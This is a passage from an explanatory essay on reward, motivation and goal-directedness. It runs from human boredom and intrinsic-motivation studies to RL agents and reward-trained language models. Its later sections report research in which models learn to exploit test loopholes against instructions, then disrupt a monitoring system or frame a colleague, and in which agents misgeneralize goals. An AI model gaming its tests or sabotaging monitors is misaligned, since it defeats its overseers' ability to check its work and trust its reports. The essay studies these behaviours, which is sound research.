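People also lose interest in activities that continue to reward them. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) attribute boredom and fatigue to opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by continuing. They propose that boredom reflects the value of exploring something else, and fatigue the value of stopping to think over past experience, which can improve later decisions. They object to another explanation, that people use up a mental resource such as glucose. If that were right, recognising faces should be more tiring than mental arithmetic, because seeing uses a great deal of the brain's glucose.

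A common rule for deciding when to explore shows how boredom could grow. It adds a bonus to the value of each activity:

bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen that activity. Suppose playing the violin is worth 1 to the girl and chess 0.5. After ten afternoons of each, both have a bonus of 0.77, so she prefers the violin by 1.77 to 1.27. If she then plays the violin on 80 more afternoons, its bonus falls to 0.32 while that of chess rises to 0.96. She now prefers chess by 1.46 to 1.32, because although the violin is still just as rewarding, she has little left to learn about how rewarding it is.

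For fatigue, Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Helton and Russell in which people had to stay alert for rare signals. Those who rested in the middle did best afterwards, and those who carried on did worst. Among people who switched to another task, those whose new task had least in common with the first recovered best. These results fit the idea that the brain uses breaks to process what it has learned, but they also fit the idea that each kind of task uses a limited resource, which recovers while people do something different. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, a large enough incentive should overcome fatigue, because it raises the value of continuing.

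An activity may therefore fail to hold someone's interest even if it is reliably rewarding. A learner that grows bored will sometimes leave its most rewarding activity, and may then discover another goal. It is harder to establish whether the feeling of boredom is the brain's estimate of this opportunity cost, because an agent could use the same rule without feeling anything.

### Paying for effort

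Effort usually feels unpleasant, but the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that the sensation of effort can itself become rewarding if reward often follows hard work. The open violin case gained value in much the same way, because praise followed it.

Clay and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. They gave 121 people a demanding memory task and paid some of them according to their effort, estimated from their cardiovascular response. Participants then chose the difficulty of a set of arithmetic problems, knowing that they would get no further reward for their performance. Those who had been paid for effort chose harder problems. Five online experiments with 1,457 people supported the result overall.

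This is fairly direct evidence that reward can create a lasting preference for a kind of activity, because the preference carried over to a different task after payment had stopped. But the experimenters measured what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it. Some participants may have learned that these experimenters approved of effort and tried to please them. The arithmetic also came soon after the memory task, so we don't know whether the preference would last for months.

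### When payment reduces interest

Other experiments found that paying people for something they already enjoy can make them do it less. In 1971, Edward Deci had 24 students solve block puzzles in three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During a break in each session, the students could keep working on the puzzles or do something else, such as read a magazine. The paid students spent about 50 seconds less on the puzzles in the third session's break than in the first session's break, while the others spent slightly longer. The difference was statistically weak.

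Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) found stronger evidence in a study of 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate, some received the certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were available in the classroom and nobody offered a reward.

| Earlier experience | Share of free time spent drawing |
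|---|---|
| Expected certificate | 8.6% |
| Surprise certificate | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

If rewards simply strengthened the action that came before them, both groups that received certificates should have drawn more. Lepper and colleagues suggested that the children who expected a certificate came to see drawing as something they did to get it. Deci proposed that people lose interest when they feel that a reward is controlling them. A defender of reward learning could instead say that the children who expected a certificate had learned to associate it with drawing, so its absence produced a negative prediction error. The children who got a surprise certificate had no such expectation. This explanation would be most convincing if the children's interest fell gradually as they drew without reward, and recovered once they no longer expected one.

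In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments. Expected rewards such as money and prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them. Unexpected rewards had no such effect, and praise increased interest by about 0.3 standard deviations.

In a 2001 meta-analysis, Cameron, Banko and Pierce disputed the general conclusion. They separated interesting tasks from dull ones and found that rewards increased people's later willingness to do the dull ones. For interesting tasks, the harm appeared when people expected a material reward only loosely tied to how well they did. Rewards tied closely to performance either increased interest or made no difference. The two sides disagree partly about which experiments to group together, but agree that praise tends to help and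 that some expected material rewards do harm.

These findings are compatible with the results on effort, because people would probably not have done the memory task for fun, and their payment depended on how hard they worked. The effect of a reward on the young violinist may depend largely on what she takes it to mean. Praise for a well-played piece shows her that she is improving, whereas a sweet promised for every half hour of practice shows her little about her playing and may give her a reason to stop practising when the sweets stop. A completely reliable reward can therefore still weaken the interest that would have kept her playing without it.

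### Enjoyment now and benefits later

Woolley and Fishbach (2017) found in *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* that how much people enjoyed pursuing their New Year's resolutions predicted whether they were keeping to them. Distant benefits, such as better health, did not, even though they are mostly why people make resolutions. Immediate rewards also predicted persistence better than delayed ones in other activities that people had chosen themselves, such as studying and exercising. Steep discounting would produce this pattern, because the enjoyment comes at once and the benefits come later.

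The results are correlations, however. People who keep running get fitter, and may enjoy it more for that reason. Distant benefits may also matter more than the results suggest. People rarely make a resolution they don't consider worthwhile, and if nearly everyone rates the benefits highly, differences in the ratings cannot predict much. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that enjoyment keeps people pursuing a goal than to the idea that it creates the goal.

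### Reward signals and felt pleasure

Reward in the formal sense need not be felt, but Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that nothing can learn from it without feeling. He holds that when a system learns from an evaluation of progress towards or away from a goal, that evaluation is the same thing as valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience.

He first argues that a learner needs to know whether a result was better or worse, not merely how far it was from the target. This evaluation, he argues, has the same structure as pleasure and displeasure, since both are positive or negative, vary in strength and depend on goals. When two things match in this way and play the same causal role, he says, it is simpler to treat them as one, just as scientists concluded that heat is molecular motion.

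Berg also cites experiments in which people's expectations changed their pain. In one, participants received the same painful heat and the same dose of a painkiller throughout. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, and expecting more pain eliminated the benefit. This shows that evaluation affects feeling, but evaluation could do this without being the same thing as feeling.

The most obvious objection is that a learner may need a positive or negative signal without needing to feel it. Berg replies that once a system represents a result as bad and uses this to avoid it, "feeling" adds nothing more. But this assumes what he has to prove, because critics accept his full description of how the system learns and still ask whether it experiences anything. The comparison with heat has the same weakness. Molecular motion explains why hot things expand and melt ice, but a signed error does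 not yet explain why pain hurts.

Berg's formula also fits some feelings poorly. He points out that someone who expects a large penalty and receives it will feel bad, although the prediction error is close to zero. He therefore calls valence "goal-relative", but his example of evaluation, the standard error δ, would not be negative in this case. Rutledge and colleagues' model similarly implies that happiness does not depend on prediction errors alone, since guaranteed rewards and expected winnings also raise it. Not every error with a direction concerns reward, either. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that in studies of perception, people tend to feel good when their predictions succeed, whereas in gambling they feel good when a result is better than predicted.

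Berg limits feelings to systems that learn, which creates another difficulty. He says a thermostat has no feelings, even though it compares the temperature with a target, because it never changes its own rules. By the same reasoning, a pain that taught someone nothing should not hurt. Rolls offers Berg some indirect support, because he thinks emotions are much weaker once an action has become a habit. But Rolls links emotion to goal-directed actions, which can continue after learning has finished, and he treats conscious feeling as a separate, larger problem.

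Evidence from the brain is also mixed. Berridge's rats lost much of their wanting but kept their liking reactions. Berg answers that wanting and liking involve different evaluations, each with its own feeling, though he admits that liking may not be an evaluation against a goal. In Rutledge and colleagues' scans, activity in the ventral striatum during the gambles predicted later happiness. But while people were considering how happy they were, their ratings were related to activity in the right anterior insula and not in the ventral striatum. The brain may therefore process a reward in one place and represent the resulting feeling partly in another.

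If Berg is right, training an artificial network already produces experience, and most of it may be unpleasant, because training works by measuring errors. This last step confuses the sign of a number with whether an experience is good or bad. Training calculates a gradient, which gives a direction of change for each of the network's internal numbers. A positive value means that lowering the number would reduce the error, and a negative value means that raising it would, so neither sign means that things are going badly. A reward signal is closer to what Berg needs, but its sign can be arbitrary. In a game of fixed length, replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1 does not change which behaviour is best. Berg could reply that valence lies in the prediction error, which would be the same in both versions once the learner had adjusted its expectations.

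He proposes some tests. If researchers removed the parts of a network that compute the error, the network should stop learning and also stop giving coherent reports of good or bad feelings. If they reversed the sign of the error, its reports should reverse too. However, a language model has learned from human writing how people describe success and failure, so its reports could follow the error signal whether or not it felt anything.

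## What simulated agents trained on reward come to pursue

Simulated agents give the clearest test of the strong claim because their weights (the numbers that learning adjusts) start at random and a researcher writes the rule for every reward. If a trained agent has a goal, it can only have come from the reward, the structure of the network and the world in which the agent trained.

All the agents described below learned by model-free methods, which provide no world model or planning procedure, so any world model they have must have formed during training.

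### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. A simulated player loses 0.1 of reward for each step.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one move to the next. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of Sokoban levels it had never seen, compared with 56% for a network whose structure imitates a planning procedure. Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether the network was planning. One sign was that it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Tucker and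 colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, put this gain at 4.7% when the network sees the opening position ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that, in a retrained version of the network, the benefit emerged within 70 million training steps. With more training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for them.

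A large stock of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Each layer of their network has 32 activations for every square of the board. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. For each square, one kind of probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never), and another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Probes given the activations did far better than probes given only the board, so the network contained information about its own future moves.

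The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the network first planned a short route through a corridor, which would have trapped the agent on the wrong side of the box, then switched to a longer route. In another, it planned to push two boxes onto the same target and then redirected one of them. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

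They then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, knowing that the agent normally takes the short one. To each square on the short route they added the probe's weights for "never", and to the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction they wanted:

new activations = old activations + probe's weights for the desired answer

An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, Bush and colleagues added random patterns of similar size. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box.

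| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely, so the smallest difference, for the box's route in layer 1, is weak evidence on its own. The other differences are hard to explain if the plans did not influence what the agent did.

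Taufeeque and colleagues read plans in a similar network without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square, and 59 of them carry planned paths. High activity at a square in a "down" channel means that a box there will move down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers edited the planned paths of the boxes and the agent to produce a different action, the agent took that action in 88% of 10,000 test moves.

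The weights show how the network builds these paths. In a "right" channel, activity spreads rightwards from a box's square, one square at a time. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. Walls add negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it. The network has learned part of a model of its world, including where a pushed box will land and which pushes are impossible. Knowing which weights extend paths, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied them by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

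This result supports the strong claim, because the network had no built-in model and learned only from reward. But the network's structure made the model easier to learn. Its activations have the same layout as the board, and it applies the same local rule at every square, which suits a game where boxes move one square at a time. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network and preliminary evidence in another game, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

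The Sokoban agents do well on the belief criterion, because they represent where their pushes will send the boxes and act on that knowledge. The desire criterion is harder to apply. Their plans lead to targets, but an unfilled target was always worth reaching in training, so we don't know what the agents would do if it weren't. The closest case to a change in worth occurs when the network has assigned a target to one box, because it then stops planning to send other boxes there. However, every training level had four boxes and four targets, so the network could have learned this directly from reward.

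### Foraging with a memory

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied recurrent agents in a world more like an animal's. The arena measures 96 × 96 squares, and the agent sees only 9 × 11 of them at a time. Food runs out in places and later returns, lakes never run dry, and predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent also observes its own health, food, drink and energy, which determine its reward at each step:

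reward = 0.1 × (1 + health + food + drink + energy)

Each term in the brackets is 1 if the agent has more than half the maximum level and −1 if it has less. An agent with plenty of everything receives 0.5 per step, one short only of food receives 0.3, and one short of everything receives −0.3. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, reward depends on the agent's internal state, but here on the current levels rather than on how much they have just improved.

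In new arenas, with their weights fixed, the trained agents explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They tended to choose places where they had eaten less often and met fewer predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse.

This behaviour meets part of the belief criterion, since the agents used information about places they could no longer see. But an agent could return to food by following a learned rule, such as heading for the least-used place it remembers, without predicting what it will find there, so the return visits are weaker evidence of planning than the edited plans in Sokoban.

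The study also provides some evidence against relying on reward alone. Some agents had a second training objective, to predict their position relative to where they had started. Agents without it could still learn to forage and did no worse in small arenas, but they did worse in large ones, where practice at predicting position helped agents cover longer distances.

### Agents that ran past the coin

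An agent can be skilful and still pursue something its trainers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

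The agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they weren't completely indifferent to it. Modest changes to the training levels also produced agents that behaved differently. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to produce agents that found coins anywhere.

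Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- Agents learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, they still went to the corner.
- Agents learned to find a yellow line. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they usually went to the gem, in 89% of 102 trials.
- Agents received a reward for each chest they opened with a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

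In each case, the training reward was consistent with more than one goal. An agent that sought yellow objects earned exactly as much reward in training as one that sought lines. This illustrates Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. It also limits the strong claim, because even if reward is enough to give an agent some goal, it may not determine which one, and the agent may come to pursue whichever goal its network learns most easily.

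Some of these agents may not have had goals. Further tests of the CoinRun agent supported "move right" over "move to the wall at the end" as a description of its behaviour, and an agent can keep moving right without representing any outcome. The maze agents are more likely to have had goals, because reaching the top right corner sometimes requires moving left or down. Hershberger's chicks mostly failed at a similar task because they kept running towards food that they could reach only by walking away from it. But the maze agents could still have learned which way to turn in each kind of passage without predicting where the turn leads.

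### Training on one goal after another

Most learners pursue more than one reward over their lives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigated how earlier training affects the goals agents acquire later. Agents were trained in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. The objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Reaching the right object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

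Much of the learning signal therefore came from punishment. With Brown and Young's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that never found the object could expect a return of about −2, while one that reached it on the next step would get 1. Ending the penalties accounts for two-thirds of that difference.

Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects, giving 96 agents with two stages of training. A further 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that had no effect on reward. To test what an agent had come to prefer, the researchers put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They ran this test 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including objects with a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes.

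Most agents behaved consistently in these tests, though nothing in training required them to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and, leaving out near ties, correctly predicted the preferred object in the rest 90% of the time.

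The scores revealed several effects of training:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, although one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
- Earlier preferences persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds.
- A repeated feature became more attractive and limited learning about a new one. Agents trained on two red objects in turn came to prefer red more strongly, but cared much less about the second object's shape than if they had trained on that object alone.
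- Order mattered when the two objects shared a feature. A cross shape was often much less attractive to an agent that met it in the second stage than to one that met it in the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common.

They explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value. Training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape until their sum reaches a ceiling. Suppose all features learn equally fast, all values start at 0 and the ceiling is 1.

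| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 at the start of the second stage because it is red. The agent has only 0.5 left to learn, which red and cross share equally. Cross therefore ends at 0.25, half of what it reaches when the agent trains on the red cross alone. The same thing happens in blocking experiments, where a familiar cue limits what an animal learns about a new one. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles a standard model of conditioning that predicts blocking.

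In the full model, features can also gain value at different speeds and affect one another. The estimated learning strengths are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. If we ignore the effects between features, cross gets about two-thirds of the value when an agent trains on a red cross, while red gets slightly more than half when it trains on a red diamond. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the lowest strength of the four colours, 1.6.

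Brown and Young compared the model with simpler alternatives. The table shows each model's average prediction error, first when they fitted it to all the agents, and then when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two.

| Model | Error for all agents | Error in predicting two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
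| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 88% of pairs, or 79% counting only trials in which the agent reached either object. An agent's preferences therefore depended on everything it had trained on, not only on its latest goal, and on which features its network learned most readily. The order of training explained little of the overall variation, so the results give limited support to shard theorists, who expect order to matter a great deal.

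Each agent trained only once, and all used the same type of network, which other researchers have found to favour shape over colour. A different network could have acquired different preferences from the same rewards.

Consistent preferences partly meet the desire criterion, but an agent can have them without representing any outcome. A robot that steers towards the brightest lamp would also rank lamps consistently. The agents could find objects in unfamiliar mazes, which suggests they had some knowledge of how to reach them. But Brown and Young recorded only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the agents predicted where their moves would lead.

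### Why none of this is a devaluation test

None of the tests on the Sokoban, CoinRun and maze agents devalued an outcome. Moving a coin shows what an agent approaches but doesn't change the coin's value. Brown and Young's second stage of training is not a substitute for devaluation either, because the agents acted and received rewards throughout it. This is like letting a rat press the lever, get the pellet and find that it is now unpleasant.

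It is also hard to devalue anything for an agent whose weights no longer change. A rat can learn in its home cage that a food makes it sick, but such an agent can learn this only from what it observes or remembers. Foraging agents are better suited to the test because they observe their own needs. But a foraging agent that stops eating when full may have learned to do so only because eating when full was never rewarded in training.

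A better test would copy the experiments in which rats eat their fill of one of two foods. Researchers could give agents separate needs for grain and sugar, and train them without ever letting them be full of grain but short of sugar. They could then let a trained agent find both foods in a new arena before putting it in that state. If it returned to the sugar straight away, it would be combining what it remembered with what it now needed. Comparing agents with and without a learned model would show whether the model was responsible.

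### Whether the goal exists only in the description

A critic may say that "goal" is just a convenient word for what these agents do. For almost any behaviour, an observer can find some reward that it would maximise.

Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is a "device" following a fixed rule. They score each explanation by the probability it assigned in advance to the path the agent took. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the reward explanation scores higher on average.

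Suppose an agent turns right at five forks in a row. An observer who thinks the agent has a goal might assume that the goal is equally likely to be on the right or the left, and that the agent turns towards it 90% of the time. This goal explanation scores 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.30. If the observer thinks a device would be equally likely to follow any of the 32 possible sequences of turns, the device explanation scores only 1/32, or about 0.03. But if the observer gives a 50% chance to the rule "always turn right" and spreads the rest evenly over the 32 sequences, the device explanation scores about 0.52, higher than the goal explanation. The test makes the comparison precise, but the result still depends on which rules the observer assumes are likely.

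Causal interventions are a better reply, because they show what produces the behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because it connects a box to a target sooner. Activity along a path does not reflect the penalty for its steps. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. An observer could say that the agent wants to use as few steps as possible, since each step reduces its reward, but this description would be wrong about the cause of the behaviour even though it fits most of what the agent does.

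Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They have good evidence for internal reasoning, and they report the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks. Their evidence about the goal is weaker, because most of their interventions changed the agent's route to a target rather than the outcome it was trying to reach.

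In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues identified circuits related to what the agent was trying to reach, and could shift its target by editing its activations. Brown and Young cite this experiment as an example of how to study an agent's values by looking inside it. If changing the agent's internal representation of a place sends it somewhere else, that representation helps to cause its behaviour, whatever an observer calls it.

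Even so, such a representation need not be a goal. Turning the dial on a thermostat also changes the temperature it maintains, but a thermostat doesn't predict what its heating will do. An agent also may not have a single target. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun, the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimates value had learned to favour a location.

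A more demanding experiment would use the Sokoban network, which is known to plan. Researchers could change its internal representation of where a target is without changing the board. If the network then planned a new route around walls to the false target, without any further editing, its actions would depend both on an outcome it represented and on its knowledge of how to get there.

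## What reward training adds to language models

Before reward training begins, a language model has already been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages and books, whereas a Sokoban agent starts with random weights. Representing what a character wants and what she might do to get it helps the model predict how a story will continue, for example one about a violinist before a competition. The model can then write as someone with that goal would, although nobody has rewarded it for pursuing a goal.

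A language model can already act on many goals before it is trained on reward, which makes its later behaviour hard to explain. If it works towards a goal after this training, the reward may have created that goal, or it may only have selected one the model could already act on.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Developers often use tasks that a program can score, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

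1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model chooses words partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following the required format, which the example below ignores.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
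4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The group's average plays the part that expected value plays in the prediction error.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
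| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, but if all 16 answers fail, the model learns nothing, because no answer is better than the others. Credit assignment is also crude, because a pointless detour in a correct answer gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way, starting from a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, although DeepSeek did not explicitly reward any of these changes.

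Reward was the only new source of learning in this experiment, but the model had already been pretrained on text. DeepSeek reports that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Each problem also stated what the model had to find, so R1-Zero, like the students who learned from meaningless patterns, got better at reaching a goal that someone else had given it.

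### Whether the abilities are new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether reward had taught them to solve new ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models they came from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

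For example, suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises its chance on the first to 90% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

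With so many attempts, a model may reach some correct answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reward training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some of the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model could solve in a set of school maths questions. The pretrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the reward-trained model to 23 of 25. Luck therefore doesn't explain much of the pretrained model's success on that set, though it may matter more on others.

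*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward can produce new abilities by improving the small steps that make up a long solution. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. Whether this is a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because the pretrained model could already do each step and would very occasionally complete all ten.

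*The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the usual reward training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve. It also cites evidence that models can improve even when the rewards are noisy or spurious, which would be strange if they were learning how to solve the problems from the reward. But it notes that some researchers see this pattern only in subjects that pretraining covered well, and report larger gains in other subjects.

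In a later experiment, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on maths problems, with and without a little teaching. Ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then tried three rounds in which they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, followed by reward training on problems of suitable difficulty. The share rose by 9.8 points. The models seem to have learned well from reward once they had seen some new solutions, but they had not found such solutions through reward training alone.

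These experiments used fairly small models, and training larger ones for much longer might produce abilities that these experiments did not find. The experiments also measured abilities, not goals. If goals work the same way, reward can strengthen only goals that the model already sometimes acts on. Pretraining would then supply the goals, and reward would determine which of them grow stronger.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

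Reward hacking means earning a reward by a trick the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed in 2025 that models which learn to do this in training also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect in two sizes each of Olmo and GPT-OSS, models whose weights are public.

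The researchers trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes in the tests. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes but asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the instructions did not mention the loopholes, but the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

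Golechha and colleagues then gave the models tests unrelated to programming problems. Two tested whether a model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after training with the documents. The two runs of each model differed only in their random starting conditions.

| Model and run | Average across all tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
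|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its comparison copy. The result for the smaller one was less clear because its comparison copy also began to misbehave somewhat. When the researchers combined the documents with instructions describing the loopholes, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before, so cheating did not spread to other conduct in every model.

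Even before any training on reward, the documents about cheating made the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model misbehave more often. This is the pretraining confound on a small scale, because the text alone changed the models' behaviour.

Some researchers have tried to limit the spread by telling a model during training that the trick is acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite evidence that it partly works. Golechha and colleagues compared six sets of instructions, including some that asked the smaller Olmo model to cheat and one that told it not to. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the instructions asked for it, but the researchers found no clear pattern in how the wording affected its other behaviour.

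### Measuring how goal-directed the models are

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(best result for its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers separately test how accurately the model can estimate the height of a single block, and use this to calculate how tall a tower it could build. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm. If it builds towers of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

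None of eight models available in spring 2025 was clearly fully goal-directed on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All eight took fewer measurements when they had to build something than when they only had to estimate the height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once before moving on. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

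These scores show how hard a model works for a goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which could lead them to stop measuring. A low score could therefore mean that the model was pursuing a different goal.

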